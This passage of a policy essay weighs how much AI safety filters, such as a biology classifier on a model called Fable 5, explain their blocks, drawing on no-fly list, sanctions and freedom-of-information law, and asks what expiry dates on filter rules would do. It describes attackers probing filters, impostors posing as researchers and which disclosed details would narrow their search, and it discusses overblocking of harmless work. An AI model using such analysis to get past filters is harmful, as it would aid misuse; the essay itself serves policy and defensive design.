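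But the model gives every error equal weight, which doesn't suit a biology filter. If letting through one dangerous request does as much harm as blocking 10,000 harmless ones, a company could rationally keep its rule secret to prevent a few more breaches, even if secrecy caused many more errors overall. The bank's applicants also all want the same loan, whereas attackers and the vaccine researcher want different answers. The model is good evidence that secrecy doesn't automatically make a filter more accurate, but it can't show that publishing a detailed biology rule would be safe.

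Secrecy can also deter people if the penalty for being caught is high enough. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asks when the police should announce which roads they are patrolling. Suppose there are ten roads, drivers gain $10 from speeding, and the fine is $50. With one secret patrol, the average fine per speeding trip is $5, so everyone speeds. Announcing the patrol would keep one road safe. With three secret patrols, the average fine is $15, so nobody speeds. Announcing them would make only three roads safe. Secrecy therefore works best when patrols are common or fines are high.

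A safety classifier checks every request, but a single block is a tiny penalty, so hiding the boundary deters hardly anyone. Staff who review accounts, by contrast, can't read everything, but they can ban a user, which is a far heavier penalty. A company therefore has good reason to keep secret which patterns of use lead to a review, just as Swire's householder has good reason to hide the camera. The company can do this and still tell users why a filter blocked a particular request.

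### Which explanations are worth withholding

How easily a request can be reworded and how quickly the company responds hardly depend on how much the company explains. The other three premises do depend on it. The table gives a judgement on each of these three, assuming in every row but the first that every block is visible.

| What the company tells the user | Do attackers learn something new? | Does it narrow their search? | Does the added harm exceed the benefit? |
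|---|---|---|---|
| That a block happened | Yes, compared with a hidden filter | Somewhat | No |
| A reason code | Rarely | Hardly at all | No |
| The text of the rule | Yes, until someone posts it | Loosely | Usually not, if it omits detailed exceptions |
| How the rule applied | Often | Depends on precision | Not if it names only the part of the request |
| How close the request was | Yes | Strongly | Yes |
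| What change would have passed | Yes | Strongly | Usually, unless the change removes the danger |

For the most dangerous biology, a company might reasonably give unverified users no more detail than a reason code. Courts and legislatures also accept some secrecy in security cases, though often with safeguards for the person affected. For ordinary cyber or AI development work, there is a fairly strong case for also naming the part of the request that triggered the filter.

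Companies should not be the only judges of whether stated reasons help attackers, because they benefit from secrecy in other ways. Swire expects firms with market power to hide more than is good for society, and his follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats security and competitive advantage as separate motives for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that worries about gaming can mask self-serving behaviour by a system's operator. They propose requiring the operator to disclose more if the system makes one kind of error far more often than the other, or if its results differ sharply between social groups, unless the operator can justify its secrecy.

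Safety filters are designed to make one kind of error more often than the other, so this test would put the burden on the company almost every time. Anthropic could probably meet that burden for the details of its biology filter by pointing to the scale of a possible disaster. It would have a harder time with its filter on frontier AI development, because the company admits it is unsure how severe the risk is and stands to gain if competitors get less help.

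### Making attackers pay for blocks

A company can also keep stating its reasons and make probing more expensive, as Anthropic does by charging for some refusals. When a guard blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the input if the category is biology, frontier AI development or extraction of the model's reasoning. Blocks at that stage are free if the category is cyber or general, or if there is no category. If the guard blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and whatever the model has already written, regardless of category.

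Anthropic charges for the categories where it measures few false positives, and it may change the list as its measurements change. This is sensible because a charge falls on everyone the filter blocks. If 95 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless, honest users pay for 95 of them, but if only ten are harmless, most of the charges fall on the attackers they are meant for. A company that wants to charge for blocks therefore has some incentive to make its filter more precise first.

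The charge is small, however. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, and the example refusal in Anthropic's documentation has 412 input tokens, so it costs about 0.4 cents. A thousand like it cost about $4. A request with a 50,000-token laboratory document attached costs 50 cents, or $500 for a thousand. That might discourage automated campaigns with long requests, but it won't stop a patient attacker who is willing to pay.

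Other measures limit probing more seriously. Refused requests count against a customer's rate limit, so attackers can't make unlimited attempts even if they can afford them. Anthropic also weighs what it calls account trust signals, and it can ban accounts. A banned attacker has to get a new account and may lose some work in progress.

However, CITP's *Security by Obscurity* relays Swire's point that secrecy makes more sense when probing is difficult or impossible. If charges and bans stop attackers from learning much by probing, each stated reason becomes more valuable to them. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to get past a filter without reasons and 800 with them. If charges, rate limits and bans allow only 500 attempts, the attacker fails either way. But if a reason cut the number needed to 400, the attacker would get through. Companies that limit probing can therefore give reason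 codes and short explanations, but not exact scores. The same restriction should apply to their answers to appeals.

Charging for refusals also strengthens the case for giving reasons. One user complained on Google's developer forum that refused Gemini 3.1 Pro requests were billed without any indication that a filter had acted. If that is accurate, the customer paid for a refusal and could not tell what to change. A company that charges for blocked requests should at least name the category that triggered the block, as Anthropic does when it can.

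Anthropic's count of false positives determines whether biology blocks carry a charge, but it leaves out harmless requests that the company meant to block. If the vaccine researcher asked Fable 5 such a question about virology through her own software, she would pay for the refusal and then for the fallback model's answer. Before charging for blocks in a category, Anthropic should therefore count all the harmless requests it blocks there, including those it blocks on purpose. It could also refund the charge whenever its staff find that a block was a mistake.

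## How law gives reasons when the details must stay secret

Governments also keep travellers off aircraft, turn people back at the border and freeze bank accounts on grounds that they say they cannot fully explain, sometimes the word of an informant or a foreign government. Courts and legislatures have usually settled such cases with a compromise between a full explanation and none, and an AI company could copy any of these compromises. One is to give the person a gist, a summary of the grounds that omits secret details but tells her enough to respond. Others are to publish the rule but hide how officials detect violations, to deny reasons only to a narrow class of abusers, and to forbid mention of one particular fact.

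### Giving the gist

In April 2010, Ayman Latif, a US Marine veteran living in Egypt, tried to fly home with his family but could not board. A month later, FBI agents told him he was on the No Fly List. He lost a disability benefit of $899 a month because he could not attend the evaluations it required. When he used the official complaints procedure, he got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that he was on the list and gave no reason.

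In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), the US District Court for the District of Oregon held that this procedure denied Latif and twelve other Americans due process. Officials needed only "reasonable suspicion" to list someone, so mistakes were likely, and a traveller who didn't know the allegation couldn't correct it. Going to court didn't help much, because judges would review the same one-sided file. The court cited the case of a woman named Ibrahim, whom officials had put on the list through human error in 2004, a mistake nobody discovered until 2013.

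The court left the government to design a better procedure and suggested two options. Officials could give each traveller an unclassified summary of the reasons, or show the secret reasons to a lawyer with a security clearance. They could refuse to do either only after weighing the traveller's particular case, and a court had to be able to review that decision.

Since 2015, a traveller who complains has been able to find out whether he is on the list. If he asks for more, the government tells him which criterion he met and, where security allows, gives him a summary of the facts. It also told several of the original thirteen that they were not on the list, which it would never have revealed in the old letters.

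Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, reviewed the new procedure as applied to four men still on the list. Three had received fairly detailed allegations, such as that one of them had admitted to weapons training in Somalia. The fourth was told only that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose of" his "travel to Yemen in 2010". None of them saw the original evidence. Judge Fisher ruled for the government but held that it may withhold a reason only if the reason is classified and truly bears on national security, and if there is no workable way to soften the unfairness, such as a summary or a cleared lawyer. The ACLU, in *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al*, objects that the government still hides its full reasons, as well as evidence that might help the ACLU's clients.

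The sentence about Yemen gives little detail, but it includes a place, a year and the officials' concern, so the man could at least document his trip. The reason code "bio" is less informative than that. Fisher also accepted the summaries partly because the government had not withheld its only or main reason from any of the four. But a flight ban is much worse than an answer from a weaker model, so a company can justify saying less than the government.

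Businesses have a right to something similar. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon in 2012. A federal committee that screens foreign investment decided that the purchase threatened national security, and the President ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had filed papers, met officials and answered their questions, but had never seen their evidence, so it didn't know which worries to address. Henderson (2014), in *Ralls v CFIUS*, held that Ralls was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but that the classified evidence could stay secret.

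The government then handed over a large volume of unclassified evidence and claimed privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. It had disclosed none of this before losing in court. An organisation that says it can't explain a decision may have a lot it can safely disclose once someone makes it review the file.

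European law sets a higher minimum. ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived in Britain for 15 years with his British wife and their children when the Home Secretary excluded him on security grounds. ZZ learned that police had found some of his belongings in Belgium in 1995, in premises where they also found weapons. But the tribunal that heard his appeal admitted that "little of the case against" him had been disclosed, and that nothing had been disclosed on "the critical issues". It explained its decision in a closed judgment that he wasn't allowed to read.

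In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the European Court of Justice held that such a person must learn the essence of the grounds "in any event". The evidence behind those grounds can stay secret if disclosing it would, for example, endanger someone's life or expose investigative methods. WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) reports that, when the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the need to protect evidence could not justify withholding the essence. The European ruling thus forbids the complete silence about a reason that an American court can sometimes accept.

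A gist can also be clear but wrong. In 2001, the United Nations put Yassin Kadi on a terrorism blacklist at the request of the United States, and the EU froze his funds. EU officials later gave him the UN's summary of reasons, which was all they had, and he disputed it in detail. The case note *Commission v. Kadi* explains that most of the reasons were specific enough for him to answer, but nobody produced evidence to support them. The European Court of Justice (2013) therefore upheld a ruling that annulled the freeze. The officials had to show that their reasons were well founded, and Kadi did not have to show that they were unfounded.

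A filter's gist would name the part of the request that caused the block and the general concern, but not the score, the exact passage or the detailed exceptions. It should be specific enough for an honest user to answer with a fact. For example, if the gist is "An attached file triggered our rule on growing human viruses", a researcher can reply that the file describes a weakened vaccine strain. Following *Kadi*, the company should also be able to show that the file caused the block.

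### Publishing the rule but not the detection method

In 2014, the US government would not release the criteria for the No Fly List. Five years later, Judge Fisher published all four in a court opinion. One covers people who pose a threat of committing terrorism against an aircraft. Knowing this is of little use to a terrorist, who would learn far more from how officials decide who poses such a threat.

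US freedom-of-information law draws a similar line. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency may refuse only under a listed exemption. One exemption covers "internal personnel rules and practices". For about thirty years, some courts stretched it to cover almost any internal document that could help people evade the law.

The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, wanted data and maps showing how far an explosion in its weapons stores might reach. The Navy refused, arguing that disclosure would threaten the security of the base. Justice Kagan, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that the exemption covers only staffing matters such as hiring, pay and discipline. She accepted that the Navy might have good reason to keep the maps secret, but said it would have to classify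 them, fit them under another exemption or ask Congress for a new one.

A narrower protection, Exemption 7(E), still lets agencies withhold law-enforcement records that would reveal techniques for investigations and prosecutions, or guidelines whose release could reasonably be expected to help people get around the law. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), a federal appeals court let the US tax agency withhold guidelines for settling disputes over one kind of tax shelter, including the range of settlements it would accept. The tax code is public, so taxpayers can find out what the law requires without knowing what settlement they could get if the agency caught them breaking it.

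An AI company could publish what its filter forbids and keep its thresholds, training examples and detection signals secret. *Milner* also suggests that "this might help someone evade the filter" is too broad a reason for secrecy, because it could apply to almost any fact about a filter. The company should list in advance the kinds of detail it withholds and explain why each is dangerous. It could easily justify withholding a threshold, but probably not the fact that a rule covers vaccine strains.

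### Withholding reasons from a defined class of abuser

The Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons has a narrow exception for spam, which covers only content that is deceptive, high-volume and commercial. Husovec points out that war propaganda would usually fall outside the exception even if it were deceptive and automated, because it isn't commercial. Since the exception depends on what the sender does, which the platform can observe, a platform can't refuse to give reasons merely because it finds a user suspicious.

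For AI filters, the equivalent abuser would combine deception with probing, such as a group that opens many accounts under false names and sends thousands of slightly different requests through them. A company could stop giving reasons to the holders of such accounts. It should require evidence of both deception and probing, because a laboratory running an automated analysis may also send thousands of similar requests without deceiving anyone. It should also tell the account holders that they will no longer receive reasons and let them object, because a misclassified laboratory might otherwise never find out. A real attacker would learn that the company had noticed the probing, but would have to start again with new accounts anyway.

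### Staying silent about a report

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and federal law forbids them from telling anyone involved that they did. British law similarly makes it a crime to tip off a suspect.

Such silence can harm the customer. In 2006 and 2007, HSBC delayed several transfers for a customer named Shah while it reported its suspicions to the authorities. It told him little more than that it was complying with its legal obligations. Shah said the unexplained delays led the authorities in Zimbabwe to seize his investments, and he sued for more than $300 million. In 2012, the High Court in London ruled for the bank, holding that an implied term in his contract let HSBC withhold information that might tip him off.

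But the duty of silence covers only the report and the suspicion behind it. HSBC did not pretend that it had made the transfers, and Shah knew they were late. The law therefore does not support hidden limits like those Anthropic first planned for Fable 5.

If an AI company's staff report an account to the police, or keep it open to see what its owner does next, they should say nothing about it and keep sending the usual block notices. If every other user gets a reason code and suspects get none, the missing code tips them off. This silence therefore works best when the company gives everyone the same limited explanation.

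### The vaccine researcher and an impostor

Suppose a well-funded group wants help growing a dangerous virus. It sets up a convincing laboratory identity, hires people who can write like virologists, and sends Fable 5 the researcher's question along with a protocol much like hers. The table compares what the group and the researcher would get under each design.

| Design | The vaccine researcher | The attacker posing as her |
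|---|---|---|
| Gist | Learns that her attachment caused the block, then removes it or explains it | Gets the same message, but the attachment is what the group wanted help with |
| Public rule, secret detection | Can check whether a rule covers her work before she asks | Can build a cover story around the rule, but doesn't see the threshold |
| No reasons for deceptive mass probing | Keeps getting reasons | Keeps getting reasons until staff detect probing on a large scale |
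| Silence about reports | Gets the ordinary notice | Gets the ordinary notice, even after staff have reported the group |

Since both get the same message, the company should ask how much it would help the attacker, even if most recipients are deserving. A gist that names the attachment passes this test fairly easily, because the group knows what it attached and could have found the trigger by trying once more without the file.

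The reply to a gist is a bigger problem. The researcher can truthfully explain that her strain is weakened, but the group can write the same sentence. The US government knew who Latif was and could check what he said about himself against other records. An AI company often knows little more about a user than an email address and a payment card. It can safely give both the researcher and the group the gist, but for dangerous biology it shouldn't release an answer based on an explanation it can't check. The researcher could still use the gist to decide whether to drop the attachment or apply for verified access.

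An attacker can also collect gists from many accounts and piece them together, because a filter applies the same boundary to everybody. This is less of a risk in no-fly cases, where a summary of one man's travel to Yemen reveals little about anyone else's file. The company can limit this risk by choosing its gists from a short, fixed list, since explanations that staff write freely for each user could reveal something new every time. With five possible triggers and ten published rules, there are at most 50 different messages, and an attacker who has seen them all can learn more only from which requests produce them.

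### Who checks the secret part

In all the gist cases, a judge could examine what the summary left out. Fisher requires the government to tell the court what it has withheld, why, and why nothing less drastic would do, and the judges in *Kashem* read the classified filings before they accepted the government's claims. In ZZ's case, the European Court of Justice held that officials must prove that disclosure would harm security, with no presumption in their favour. If a court finds that a ground could safely be disclosed and the officials still refuse, it must decide the case without that ground. The European Court of Justice also made clear in *Kadi* that secrecy does not justify keeping evidence from the EU's own courts.

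The comparison with AI filters fails here because nobody outside the company normally sees a classifier's full rules, threshold or training examples. When Anthropic says more detail would help attackers, the vaccine researcher has to take its word for it. She can't tell whether a gist is a fair summary or whether a published rule matches what the filter does. Without an outside check, a company could adopt all four designs and still hide details only because they are embarrassing.

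A security-cleared outside reviewer could fill part of this gap, and Britain's special advocates are a useful model. The Attorney General appoints these lawyers to represent a person in hearings that the person and his own lawyers can't attend. They read the secret material, cross-examine witnesses and argue for more disclosure. Once they have read the material, they need the tribunal's permission to discuss the case with him. He can still write to them, but without that permission they can only acknowledge his letter. ZZ's two special advocates had to answer the secret allegations without asking him about them.

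This handicap would matter less for a filter. ZZ's case depended on what he had done in the 1990s, and he knew more about that than anyone else. Whether a biology rule is too broad depends mostly on the rule and the science, so a reviewer could interview vaccine researchers before reading the secret rules. One review would also serve everyone the rule blocks, whereas each person in ZZ's position needs a separate hearing.

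The reviewer might be a biologist with security experience, bound to secrecy and working on the company's premises. Reading the rules would not be enough, because a classifier guard doesn't consult them when it scores a request. The reviewer would also need to run test requests and read a random sample of blocked ones, with users' names removed. That should be enough to answer three questions:

- Would the details that the company withholds really help an attacker?
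- Do its notices name what actually triggered the block?
- How many of the blocked requests are harmless, including those it blocks on purpose?

The reviewer could publish the main findings and give the company the sensitive ones in a separate report, much as the tribunal in ZZ's case issued an open and a closed judgment.

A company can easily ignore a reviewer who can only advise. The European cases suggest two requirements that would help. If a company won't show the reviewer its evidence that a filter rule is needed, the public report should call the rule unsupported. If the reviewer finds that a ground could safely be disclosed and the company still refuses to disclose it, the company should not rely on that ground when it answers an appeal. A company could accept both requirements by contract, but only legislation could stop it from dropping them when they became inconvenient.

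A serious objection is that every extra reader could leak the secret. Fisher cites an earlier case in which showing sensitive information to a few lawyers led to the unauthorised disclosure of military secrets. A company should therefore use very few reviewers and might let them read its most dangerous test cases only on its own machines. It should also appoint them before disputes arise. In *Kashem*, the option of showing secret reasons to a cleared lawyer didn't help the four men, because the record didn't show that any of their lawyers had a clearance.

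Independence is harder to secure. A reviewer Anthropic chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Government scientists are independent of the company, but they are subject to pressure for more blocking, as the June export controls showed. The auditors who will examine ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act are a better starting point, although OpenAI will pay them and their remit may not cover its chat filters. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the reviewers and charging the company for their work. The reviewers should include at least one working scientist from the field the filter restricts, because someone who has grown a vaccine strain will recognise a harmless protocol more quickly than a lawyer or a security official.

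## What happens when public safety rules expire by default

A scientist who reviews a biology rule may find that it blocks far too much harmless work, but the rule stays in force until somebody changes it. Under a sunset clause, the rule expires on a set date unless the people who want to keep it get it renewed. American legislatures have put such clauses on public safety rules for fifty years. The clauses have ended some useless rules, but also a security programme that the House of Representatives had voted almost unanimously to keep.

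### What happens if nobody acts

People use "sunset" loosely for several ways of revisiting a rule. To tell them apart, suppose that everyone responsible for the rule does nothing.

| Arrangement | Result if nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | US security rules for chemical plants, until July 2023 |
| Duty to review | The rule continues, but the agency has broken its duty | US rules that weigh heavily on small businesses |
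| Temporary emergency measure | The rule usually ends | A two-year US ban on a new drug |
| Ordinary amendment | The rule continues unchanged | Any rule that an agency may rewrite when it likes |

The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires US agencies to review each small-business rule within ten years. An agency that skips the review may face a lawsuit, but the rule stays in force.

An emergency measure has an end date because the agency skipped the usual evidence and consultation, and the law limits how long a rule made that way can last. A sunset clause can apply even to a rule that went through the full procedure.

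### The argument for expiry

The case for sunset clauses has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules outlive the reasons for them.
2. Inertia protects them, because repeal takes work and few people gain enough from it to do that work.
3. A deadline forces the people who want a rule to produce evidence that it still helps.
4. So a rule should expire unless someone renews it on the strength of that evidence.

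*Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, an order that President Trump signed in April 2025, says that regulations "linger in such volume that serious reexamination seldom occurs". Few people would dispute that, and the disagreement is mostly about what a deadline does.

Officials may renew a rule as a formality, by copying out the reasons they gave last time. Anyone with the power to block a renewal can demand something unrelated in return for letting it pass. A rule that most people want can lapse by accident because the legislature ran out of time. A single sunset clause rarely has all these faults. If renewal is easy, few rules will lapse by accident and nobody will have much to bargain with, but officials won't have to produce much evidence that a rule is still needed.

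### Fifty years of reviews in American states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. It gave licensing boards and other state agencies end dates, and analysts reviewed each agency before its date. About three dozen states had similar laws within five years, but Kearney (1990) found in *Sunset* that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of staff time, and the boards under review lobbied hard to survive.

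Licensing boards usually survived sunset review. *The De-Licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in about forty years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, which is good evidence that renewal was close to automatic for these boards. The reviews may still have been useful, because a review can improve an agency without ending it. In Texas, which passed its sunset law in 1977 and still uses it, legislators often rewrite an agency's powers in the same bill that renews it. The law firm Jones Day (2025) found similarities between that law and Trump's energy order, although the Texas law applies to whole agencies and the order applies to individual rules.

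Texas also had a clear case of hostage-taking in 2017. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up a bill to keep several agencies from expiring, including the board that licenses the state's doctors, although nobody in the dispute had argued that Texas should stop licensing doctors. Patrick wanted a special session on property taxes and on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators then renewed the board.

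Colorado did let one safety rule, the licensing of funeral directors, expire in the early 1980s. In October 2023, investigators found nearly 200 decaying bodies at a funeral home in the town of Penrose, and the next year the state passed a law to bring licences back. Licensing might not have stopped the owners. But when a rule prevents something rare, reviewers who check it every few years will probably find no sign that it works, and may conclude that it is unnecessary.

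### The day chemical-plant inspections stopped

From 2007, the US government's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards regulated security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, which had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fencing, access and background checks. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. On 26 July, opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill, and the Senate soon left for its summer break. The programme expired on 28 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

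Senator Rand Paul had argued that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated other rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had compared the standards with eight other federal programmes and found some duplication in six of them. It had also found gaps where the law exempted certain plants. These findings support trimming some requirements and extending others, but on the day of the deadline the Senate could only renew the whole programme or let it lapse.

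The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer inspect plants, make them report dangerous chemicals or hold them to their own security plans, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. The roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs but moved to a voluntary scheme, Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported.

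Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, gave the agency's account of the first four months. Its staff had been making 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which found security gaps, and checking 9,000 names a month against the terrorist watchlist. Over its lifetime, the name-checking scheme had identified more than ten people with possible terrorist ties, and Murray, who led the programme, concluded that it would probably have caught another in those four months.

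Those figures don't quite support that conclusion. The scheme produced ten or so matches in nearly eight years, or about one every nine months, so there would probably have been no matches to miss in a four-month gap. But the gap has now lasted more than three years, and at the same rate about four people would have gone unnoticed, although some of them might have been on the watchlist by mistake, as some travellers on the No Fly List were.

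The programme had still not returned when GAO's *Chemical Security* appeared in September 2026. When it ended, it was continuously vetting about 500,000 people against the watchlist, which plant owners can't access to do the vetting themselves. CISA told GAO that the loss left a significant risk of attack by insiders, but it had not assessed how the end of the programme had affected security overall. It no longer received inspection data, and it did not keep the old data in a form that GAO could readily review. The rule had been producing the evidence about itself, so that evidence stopped when the rule expired, although in theory a deadline makes people gather it.

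### One deadline for thousands of rules

After Britain left the European Union, it kept thousands of EU laws in force, including rules on food, chemicals and working hours. In September 2022, the government introduced a bill under which most of them would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them.

Nobody had a complete list of these laws. The government's public catalogue listed about 2,400 in mid-2022 and about 4,800 by May 2023. A law that officials had missed would have lapsed without anyone deciding that it should. That May, Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, dropped the automatic expiry and complained that departments had concentrated on which laws to preserve instead of on meaningful reform. The Act passed in June listed 587 laws for repeal, many long obsolete, and left the rest in force. It gave ministers until 23 June 2026 to revoke or replace others.

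Badenoch complained that, with so many laws due to expire on one day, officials had time to ask whether each could safely lapse but not whether a better one was possible. This counts against the third premise.

Trump's order of April 2025 was nearly as broad. It required several agencies to add a "conditional sunset date" to every regulation they had issued under a list of energy and environmental statutes. Existing rules would expire after one year, and new ones after at most five, unless the agency renewed them. It could renew a rule any number of times, for up to five years each, but only after inviting public comment and finding an extension warranted.

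The agencies have applied the order narrowly. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (2025) left out rules it needed to carry out its legal duties and chose 53 it considered outdated, seldom used or duplicative. One had mattered only between 2003 and 2005. Seventeen others set out a procedure for petitions under provisions Congress had already repealed. The commission withdrew one expiry date after an objection and set the others for 5 December 2026, unless it extends them. It could have repealed such rules in the ordinary way, so the exercise is a weak test of whether sunset clauses work.

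The Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a better test of expiry by default. In December 2025, it proposed an end date for its rule on aircraft impacts, which requires anyone who wants to build a reactor to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit it. Some commenters objected, and the commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) withdrew that date but confirmed the other proposed end dates, which fall on 8 January 2027. Three months later, the commission set an end date for the aircraft rule after all. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*, the rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the commission extends it.

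The Department of Energy withdrew its own version in July 2026, four days before it was due to take effect, and a replacement is pending. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* describes one objection, that rules could expire even if the department never held the promised consultation. This is a serious problem in American law because expiry by default can remove a safety rule with less explanation than an ordinary repeal would need. When an agency scrapped its airbag requirement in the 1980s, the Supreme Court insisted on a reasoned explanation, but an agency that lets a deadline pass may never write one.

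### A surveillance power as a bargaining chip

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchanged with Americans, without a separate court order for each target. Congress created the power in 2008 with an end date and renewed it several times. The power seems ideal for a sunset clause because the programme is secret and legislators might otherwise seldom examine it.

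In this case, the deadlines were better at producing amendments than evidence. Congress made 56 changes when it renewed the law in 2024, but CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* reports that, as the next deadline approached, supporters and critics could not agree on what the figures showed about the effect of those changes.

Votes on a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal failed in April 2026. Congress then extended the law to the end of that month (Michigan Public, 2026), and later for another 45 days. Talks on a longer renewal collapsed over Trump's choice of a housing official for a top intelligence post, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). The law lapsed on 12 June. Three days later, Trump was refusing to back a renewal unless Congress also passed a voting bill (Viviani,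 *Trump won’t back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too*, 2026). Neither the appointment nor the voting bill had any bearing on whether the surveillance was useful or lawful.

But collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force continue until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. The law was still lapsed on 20 November 2026. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress met, while Senator Ron Wyden was holding out for major reforms. Reformers have long wanted a warrant requirement.

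The chemical-plant law had no such transition, and its inspections stopped at once. A transition makes a missed deadline much less dangerous, but it also removes some of the pressure to meet it. The surveillance agencies could keep collecting for nine months after their statute expired in June, so Congress could put off the argument until the winter.

### Provisional measures under scientific uncertainty

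A company may set a wide safety margin before it knows how much danger the margin prevents, and international food law deals with a similar problem. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country may normally restrict imports on health grounds only if it has enough scientific evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets the country act provisionally on the information it has, but the country must seek the information it needs for a more objective assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

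Japan lost a WTO case on this point in 1999. To keep out the codling moth, it made exporters prove that their fumigation worked on each variety of a fruit, even if they had already proved it for another variety. The Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for evidence on whether the variety made a difference, and had not reviewed its rule within a reasonable period. The length of that period depends partly on how hard the missing information is to get. Japan could have got it fairly easily, so four years was too long.

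In 2003, Japan lost another case, about a disease of apple trees. The Appellate Body held that scientific uncertainty is not the same as insufficient evidence. Scientists had long studied the disease, and their work pointed to a negligible risk from ripe, healthy apples. Some doubt nearly always remains, so a country can't keep a provisional measure merely because of it.

Article 7 of EU Regulation 178/2002, the Union's general food law, has a similar structure. The EU may adopt provisional measures if an assessment of the available information finds a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty remains. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary. The EU must review them within a period that depends on how serious the risk is and what kind of information would resolve the uncertainty.

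Neither article contains a sunset clause. If nobody reviews a provisional measure, it stays in force until someone challenges it, which can take a long time. In 2003, the EU provisionally banned five growth hormones in cattle while it sought more complete evidence, and the ban was still in place twenty years later.

Food law requires rule-makers to look for the missing evidence while the measure is in force, which most sunset clauses do not. A rule-maker with only an end date can wait until the last month and then renew out of caution, and one with only a duty to review can put the review off. If a rule had both, it would be harder to keep through neglect, and whoever decided on renewal would have a review to draw on.

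### Emergency rules and the race to replace them

Emergency drug bans in the United States expire by default. The Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a new drug for two years to prevent an imminent hazard, without first completing the usual scientific review. It can extend the ban by one year if it has started work on a permanent one.

In February 2018, it used this power to ban an entire class of chemicals related to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Some scientists objected that the class included harmless compounds and possibly some useful medicines, and that the ban made these harder to study. The order was due to end within three years. Congress had to revisit the ban many times because its extensions often lasted only a few months, but it never let the ban lapse. In July 2025, Congress made the ban permanent, still covering the whole class.

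Emergency workplace safety rules can end before permanent ones are ready. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately if workers face a "grave danger". It then has six months to issue a permanent standard. OSHA issued an emergency standard in June 2021 to protect healthcare workers from COVID-19. That December, as the Omicron variant was spreading, it announced that it could not finish the permanent standard in time and withdrew almost all of the emergency one.

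Nurses' unions argued in court that OSHA's emergency standard should have continued by default, because under the statute such a standard stays in effect until a permanent one replaces it. In 2022, a federal appeals court refused to order OSHA to keep the standard or to finish the permanent one. OSHA gave up on the permanent rule in January 2025.

Whether an emergency rule outlived its deadline depended more on how much work renewal took than on how much people needed the rule. The drug ban survived because Congress could extend it with a line in a spending bill. OSHA had to complete a full rulemaking in six months, although GAO had found in 2012 that OSHA's safety standards took more than seven years on average.

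## What an expiry date on an AI filter would do

Renewing a filter rule would take an AI company far less work than OSHA's six-month rulemaking. A manager at Anthropic could probably do it in an afternoon, so few needed rules would lapse for lack of time. But companies forget dates, lose the employee responsible and put off awkward decisions. A company that adopts expiry dates therefore has to decide what its filter does after a missed deadline, and the best choice depends on what is expiring.

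### Four things that could lapse

An end date could apply to a whole category, such as everything that Fable 5's biology filter blocks. It could apply only to the width of the safety margin, so that after that date the filter would still block dangerous requests but let through more of the probably harmless ones. It could apply to an emergency patch that a company adds to stop one reported way around the filter. Or it could apply to a restriction on one account, such as a lock on biology questions for a user who has triggered the filter many times.

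| What could lapse | What happens if it does | Who would notice | Sensible default if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole category | The full model answers dangerous requests along with harmless ones | Honest users; perhaps nobody would notice the misuse until an attack | Keep the rule |
| The width of the safety margin | More borderline requests get through | Honest users, quickly | Narrow to a boundary tested in advance |
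| An emergency patch | The reported technique works again | Anyone who knows the technique | Remove the patch if the technique yields little that weaker tools can't |
| A restriction on one account | The user gets normal service back | The user; staff only if they still watch the account | End it, unless it followed serious misuse |

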